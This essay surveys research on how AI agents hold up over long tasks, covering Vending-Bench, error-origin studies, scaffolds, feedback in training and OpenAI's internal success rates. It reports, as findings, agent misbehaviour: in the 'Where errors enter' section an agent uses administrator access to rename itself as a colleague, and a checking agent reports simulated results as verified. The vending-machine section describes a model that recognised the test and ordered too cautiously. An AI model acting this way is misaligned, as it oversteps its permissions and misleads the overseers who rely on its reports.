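Stronger models have similar problems in more realistic work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested models on data analyses that continue over many turns. Depending on the model, 52% (GPT-5.4) to 69% (Kimi K2.6) of errors came from forgetting earlier information, using the wrong version of an analysis, or building on an earlier mistake. In the last and most common case, the model did the current step correctly but started from a wrong result that it had failed to check or fix. OpenAI's coding agent Codex classified the errors, and people audited its work.

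Like desktop agents, agents that type commands make progress on tasks they don't finish. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32 of 77 tasks. For several middle-ranking models, the average score with partial credit was 20 to 50 percentage points higher than the share of tasks solved. The scores don't show why tasks were left unfinished, but inaccurate clicks can't be the cause.

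### A year with a vending machine

In the best-known test of whether agents stay coherent, an agent manages a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each decision is simple, but a run produces tens of millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

Petersson (2025) found in *Vending-Bench* that even models that usually made a profit sometimes failed badly. Some forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, and others fell into long, irrelevant "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. The failures had no clear connection with when the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, filled up. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, points out that these failures don't fit a smooth accumulation of errors, because the same model could do well in one run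 and collapse in another.

The newer version lasts a simulated year and starts the agent with $500. Suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, and customers may demand refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average final balances, rounded here to the nearest $100:

| Model | Balance after a year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
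| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the best agents can now stay on task far longer than a typical desktop workflow requires. But they still forget details. Andon Labs says models misremember prices all the time, so it counts a false price as a lie only if the agent had the true figure available or invented one on purpose.

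Differences between models now seem to depend more on business decisions than on memory. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in the vending-machine test in November. The model recognised the test, suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were tricks, and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. A better memory wouldn't have corrected this excessive caution.

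The benchmark can't be converted into a time horizon, because it has no human completion time and no point at which the work is correct or incorrect. Mistakes are also easier to recover from than in most projects. An agent that overpays for one delivery loses a little money and can do better next week, but a wrong assumption in a software design may spoil everything built on it.

### Where errors enter

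*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited. When the run ended 81 turns later, it was still reporting that it was waiting. It remembered the task but had failed to check whether the message had reached the right person.

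Wang and colleagues traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents to see how common such failures are. In the runs that allowed the comparison, the typical error occurred 18% of the way through, and its consequences became visible much later.

| Origin of the error | Runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 |
| Invented fact or result | 25 |
| Misread or ignored observation | 10 |
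| Poor coordination between agents | 8 |
| Faulty tool or interface | 7 |
| Faulty task description | 4 |
| Outside system | 1 |

Interface faults started only 7 of the 95 failures, although some of the agents browsed the web. Poor perception may also explain some of the ten failures that began with a misread or ignored observation, but the two categories together account for less than a fifth of the total.

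In 68 runs, the agents received or produced evidence of the error before the final failure, but they acted on it in only seven. These were mainly failures to check. In 41 runs an agent had the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified.

Agents were no better at recovering from errors. They responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but never completely removed the error. Typically, the new plan was based on the same false belief that had caused the trouble. In 35 runs, restoring the agent's own state to a point before the error would have been enough to recover. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated the error after being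 restored.

The sample makes recovery look rarer than it is, because it contains only failures. If an agent found and fixed its mistake, the run would often have succeeded and so wouldn't appear. Many runs were also short, with a median of 9 steps in the largest group and 33 in the next. Claude did the labelling, and in 52 of 88 runs the step it chose as the origin was within one step of the decisive mistake that people had marked. Some failures weren't entirely the agents' fault. In 26 of the 58 runs from one source collection, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the surrounding software then submitted an answer that no agent had written.

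### Notes, checks and teams

An agent's scaffold can help its model remember earlier work and catch mistakes. It can store notes outside the context window, replace old history with a summary (known as compaction), or have a second model check the work. Several agents can also divide the work, so that each has less to remember. The growth in software horizons shows that the limit on task length can rise. Under Ord's original model, an increase from 100 minutes to 40 hours would mean that the hazard per minute of human time had fallen 24-fold. Better models and better scaffolds probably both contributed, but few experiments measure their effects separately.

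Serval measures external memory most cleanly. Irrelevant text before each record made the small model lose count in 15 of 20 runs. When the correct count also appeared before each record, the model never lost count. The same kind of reminder fixed the deliberately corrupted count within two steps in all 20 runs. But the reminders came from a program that had the correct count. A working agent has to write its own notes, and a wrong note could persist just as the wrong count did.

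Giving a model extra information can also make it perform worse. When Serval listed the codes the model had already seen, the model's rate of first errors in recognising repeats halved, but it lost count in every run. Repeating the rules before each record was worse, with the model making a recognition error within 25 steps in all eight runs.

For stronger models, the evidence is less specific about which parts of a scaffold help. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for simulated three-dimensional worlds. On one type of task, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked in Codex, and Claude Fable 5.1's score also fell more gradually in its own coding scaffold. These scaffolds combine several aids, so the comparison doesn't show whether memory, checking or something else helped. Vending-Bench 2 has a similar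 problem, because Andon Labs added better notes and reminders but changed the suppliers and the scoring at the same time.

Checking could have a large effect because it lowers the error rate that compounds over a task. An agent with 99% success per step has a 4% chance of completing 318 steps. If a check caught and repaired nine in ten of its mistakes, that chance would rise to 73%. The checker would have to notice what the agent missed, and asking models to verify their own answers didn't fully solve the problem in Sinha and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent checker reading the evidence the agent hadn't used could have found the error in 70 of their 95 failures. They did not rerun the agents with such a checker, so it is unknown how many failures it would have prevented.

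None of these experiments tests compaction by itself. Serval's results suggest that a useful summary would have to preserve exact values, because the model had no other way to correct its count. Desktop agents sometimes lost such details when they kept them only in a compressed record.

Requirements can also disappear when one agent hands a task to another. All the runs in Wang and colleagues' sample came from systems designed for several agents. In ten of those runs, the manager agent passed on a garbled or substituted task description, so the agents doing the work never saw the real question.

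## Fast feedback and judgement

Agents have the longest task horizons in software and mathematics, which are also the fields where a program can most often check a result within seconds. Agents may do well where such checks exist and poorly where a person has to judge the work. If so, their performance should also vary within software, even though nearly all software work reaches them as text. It does vary, but some of the variation may occur because agents don't know things that the people around them know.

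### What quick checks do for a model

AI companies use reinforcement learning to train models on verifiable tasks. A model might make 16 attempts to repair the same bug, and a program runs the tests on each one. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If four attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. A common method subtracts this average from each reward, which gives passing attempts 0.75 and failing ones −0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in the passing attempts.

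If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. A model with a 25% chance of success on each attempt will almost always succeed at least once in 16 attempts, but a model with a 1% chance will do so only about 15% of the time. Long projects are hard to train on even when a program can check the result, because successes are rare and each attempt takes a long time. Developers can reduce this problem by giving credit for partial progress.

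Other work has no such check. Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Even a good idea can fail if the experiment is too small. Developers can have people or other models rate the plan instead, but training then rewards whatever the raters like.

Quick checks also help an agent after training. A coding agent can use them to catch many of its own mistakes, whereas an agent planning a study can often check its plan only against its own judgement.

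The training explanation, unlike accumulated error, predicts that models will have trouble judging even a page or two of text, where there is little to forget and hardly any time for mistakes to build up.

### Short tests of judgement

Kinniment and colleagues included tasks in METR's November update that require the kind of judgement AI researchers need. Models had improved at designing new evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

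The two results can both be true if a passable design meets the bar but METR's researchers need a better one. A grade in words can't be converted into a time horizon, so nobody can say whether this ability is growing as fast as the software horizon. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks like this to remain hard to establish.

In another test, in November, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar, possibly identical, test in September to evaluate Opus 5.5 before its release. That test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, uses conceptual arguments that already have ratings. Scoring an argument requires no mouse, no tools and little memory, so neither a poor interface nor a long task explains the result.

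*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test from Anthropic's research programme, shows the size of the shortfall more clearly. Models had to judge which of two AI safety research proposals, both written by Claude Opus 4.6, was better. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The test includes only judgements that the researchers said they held with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs.

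They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the final labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, chance could move Fable 5's score by about 10 percentage points either way, so it may have been barely better than guessing but was probably worse than a human researcher.

The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who could share a mistaken preference. It also leaves out pairs the experts were unsure about, so it may make people look more consistent than they are in everyday research. Still, the result fits the training explanation well. Choosing between two proposals is a short task, and Baig and colleagues picked it because no program can verify the answer.

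### Work that people grade

Automatic tests can also make finished software look better than it is. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, because of the quality of the code and breaches of their projects' conventions. The maintainers' review is an example of holistic grading, in which a person decides whether the work as a whole is good enough to use.

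The effect on a time horizon could be substantial. At an agent's 50% horizon, half of its attempts pass the tests. If maintainers rejected half of those, only a quarter of all attempts would be acceptable. At METR's usual slope of 0.6, the horizon would then be about 3.6 times shorter, falling from 40 hours to about 11, for example.

That calculation applies a result from short bug fixes to much longer work, where maintainers might reject a larger or smaller share of changes. Maintainers also reject some changes written by people, so strict reviewing may explain part of the difference. METR's tasks differ from SWE-bench too, and METR's reviewers already look for runs that pass without doing the work. The factor of 3.6 therefore illustrates how much the grading standard matters, but it is not a correction to METR's figures.

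Epoch AI used human graders for a broader range of work. In Hong's test of six models on the group's own tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded against the standard for employees, but no model met that standard on any task. As with the partial scores on desktop benchmarks, a model can average a high score without producing any work that is ready to use.

The two models are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher on Epoch AI's own work. So the index barely reflects whatever made Fable 5.2 better at this work. Two Claude models matched a contractor when analysing a data centre, so how far the models fell short varied by task.

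On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt. They had trouble picking out the most important findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference matters especially for long projects. Without an automatic test, an agent must judge for itself whether to continue, revise or start again, and it will rarely revise a first attempt that it rates too highly.

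Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar split between building and judging. They gave agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and the models were older than those in Epoch AI's test. But trouble with tools is unlikely to explain the rejections, because the agents completed the engineering.

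### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has far more data on real work because its researchers give coding agents tasks all day. Its November report estimates how often agents completed such tasks without human intervention. The table combines the rates in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) with the horizons that METR's curve gives if typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

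| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon in October was about one-eighteenth of the working week that Faisal reports for recent models on METR's tasks. It had grown 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon had grown by only about 30%. The 80% figure is much less certain, because no group of tasks came near 80% success, so the curve has to extend from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

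OpenAI said in September that, for an earlier set of these figures, it used an AI agent to classify each task's outcome and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November figures use the same method, they exclude much of the work that is hardest to verify, and the true success rate on all delegated work could be lower.

The researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they may keep the ones they expect an agent to fail at. This would make agents look more capable across research as a whole than they are. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what agents wrote in August, so the success rates cover little of the work that depends most on judgement. But researchers have also been delegating longer and more complex tasks as agents improve, so the success rates understate the agents' progress.

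OpenAI's standard is stricter because it counts only unaided successes. Based on the September figures, including successes that involved an intervention would have more than doubled the success rate for tasks of four to eight hours. An intervention might mean that a researcher corrected a serious mistake, supplied a missing file name or changed their mind, and these cases have different implications for what the agent can do.

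Success also varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If the two kinds of task were equally long, and the slope were METR's usual 0.6, the horizon would be 16 times as long for monitoring as for inference code. Both are technical work that agents do mainly through text, so perception would explain little of this difference.

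It is less clear that feedback explains the difference. Code is supposed to be easy to test, so a simple version of the feedback explanation would predict high success on inference code. Serving code may be harder to test, because it has to be fast and reliable on many machines at once, and some faults appear only under heavy use. But monitoring jobs may also be shorter or easier, and Udinmwen describes the inference tasks as complex. To test the explanation properly, OpenAI would have to compare tasks of the same length that differ in how quickly someone can check them.

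### Naam's critique

The writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. At 80% success, the horizons that Naam converts from Epoch Capabilities Index scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam takes Google's data from its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. The horizon forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about rapid AI progress, is 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times as long as Google's.

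Naam attributes much of the gap to how researchers build benchmarks. A program must be able to mark each task as a success or a failure, so designers tend to leave out the messier parts of real work. This applies the feedback explanation to measurement. Even if a model were equally able at every kind of task, its horizon would be longer on a benchmark of clear-cut tasks than in ordinary work.

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, whose tasks are more verifiable but also easier. The difference in difficulty makes it harder to tell how much of the gap comes from verifiability.

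Naam's most striking ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, compare each company's internal horizon with a converted horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models of any company. These figures imply an internal horizon of about nine minutes for Google. Naam considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors, in which case these ratios partly measure the difference between companies. Naam points out that Anthropic hasn't published comparable internal data, so outsiders can't test this. The ratios of 33 and 41 avoid the problem because they compare the same companies' models with each other.

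The Epoch Capabilities Index may also be a poor basis for estimating METR horizons. This gives little reason to lower the ratio of 33, because the conversion for OpenAI's models roughly agrees with the 80% horizon implied by Faisal's report. It is a stronger objection to the figure of 26.7 hours, which is more than three times the horizon implied by that report.

The third objection is that some of the researchers' requests may be impossible. An agent asked to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make an experiment give a result it can't give, will fail no matter how capable it is. This affects an 80% horizon severely, because if a fifth of all requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could succeed on at most 80% of them.

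The table shows how much this could matter, using curves refitted after removing an assumed share of impossible tasks from both of OpenAI's groups.

| Assumed share of impossible requests | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| none | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 77 minutes |

If 30% of the requests were impossible, the gap with the converted benchmark horizon would shrink from 33-fold to about sevenfold. A share that high seems unlikely, particularly since OpenAI may already have excluded some impossible tasks as uncertain. At 15%, the gap would still be about sixteenfold. Impossible requests could therefore explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

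They could do more to weaken Naam's claim about growth. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply, and the first row of the table shows the same. But in the last row, the horizon triples in seven months, or doubles about every four, which is close to the pace Faisal reports for METR's tasks. The 50% horizon also grew quickly, even without correction. Slow growth at 80% could mean that agents remain unreliable on ordinary work, or that researchers keep making some requests that no one could fulfil.

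### Missing context

Little of the work in these tests depends on vision or clicking, so perfect perception wouldn't prevent most of the failures, although some desktop failures may still have a visual cause. A more serious alternative to the judgement explanation is that agents don't know enough about the particular project. They usually know only what somebody has written down and given them access to, so they can miss things an employee would know, such as which results a manager distrusts, why a team abandoned an earlier design and which file everyone has stopped using.

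This could account for much of Naam's gap. METR times skilled outsiders, and on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. OpenAI sorts its tasks by an estimate of how long a human would take. If the estimate assumes a researcher who already knows the project, a task OpenAI puts at two hours could take one of METR's outsiders 10 to 36 hours.

OpenAI's internal 80% horizon of 16 minutes becomes between 80 minutes and almost five hours when converted into outsiders' time in this way. The converted benchmark horizon would then be about two to seven times as long as that, instead of 33 times. METR's ratio comes from a few tasks in one organisation's code, and OpenAI's estimates may not assume an insider. But the possible error is so large that Naam's ratios can't be read as a direct measure of poor judgement.

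Missing context may also explain some of the other results. The maintainers who rejected working code did so partly because it broke conventions, as a newcomer's code might. Some of the interventions at OpenAI may have supplied facts that the agent had no way to find. METR's researchers know which evaluations they have and which they need, so a model without that knowledge could produce a sound design that is of no use to them.

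The short tests of judgement are harder to explain this way. In *TASTE*, the models and the researchers saw the same two proposals, and in a test such as METR's they saw the same arguments. The experts also had years of experience, including a sense of which kinds of experiment tend to fail. But that sense is most of what people mean by good research judgement, and nobody could have given it to the model in another document.

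Epoch AI's results suggest the same. More background might help a model choose which findings to emphasise, but it wouldn't obviously stop the model from settling for its first attempt or preferring its own work to something better. Contractors also lack much of an employee's background, and two Claude models matched them at analysing a data centre. On that task at least, the models may fall short of an employee's standard mostly because they lack context.

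An experiment could test whether agents mainly lack context or judgement. Researchers would give an agent and a skilled outsider the same open-ended project and written brief, then have people grade the results without knowing who produced them. The researchers would repeat this with a new agent and a new outsider, giving both the insiders' notes, messages and records of failed attempts as well. If this material brought the agent up to the standard of an employee, missing context would be the main problem. If the outsider did better than the agent both times, the agent would need better judgement, and a longer brief would not be enough.
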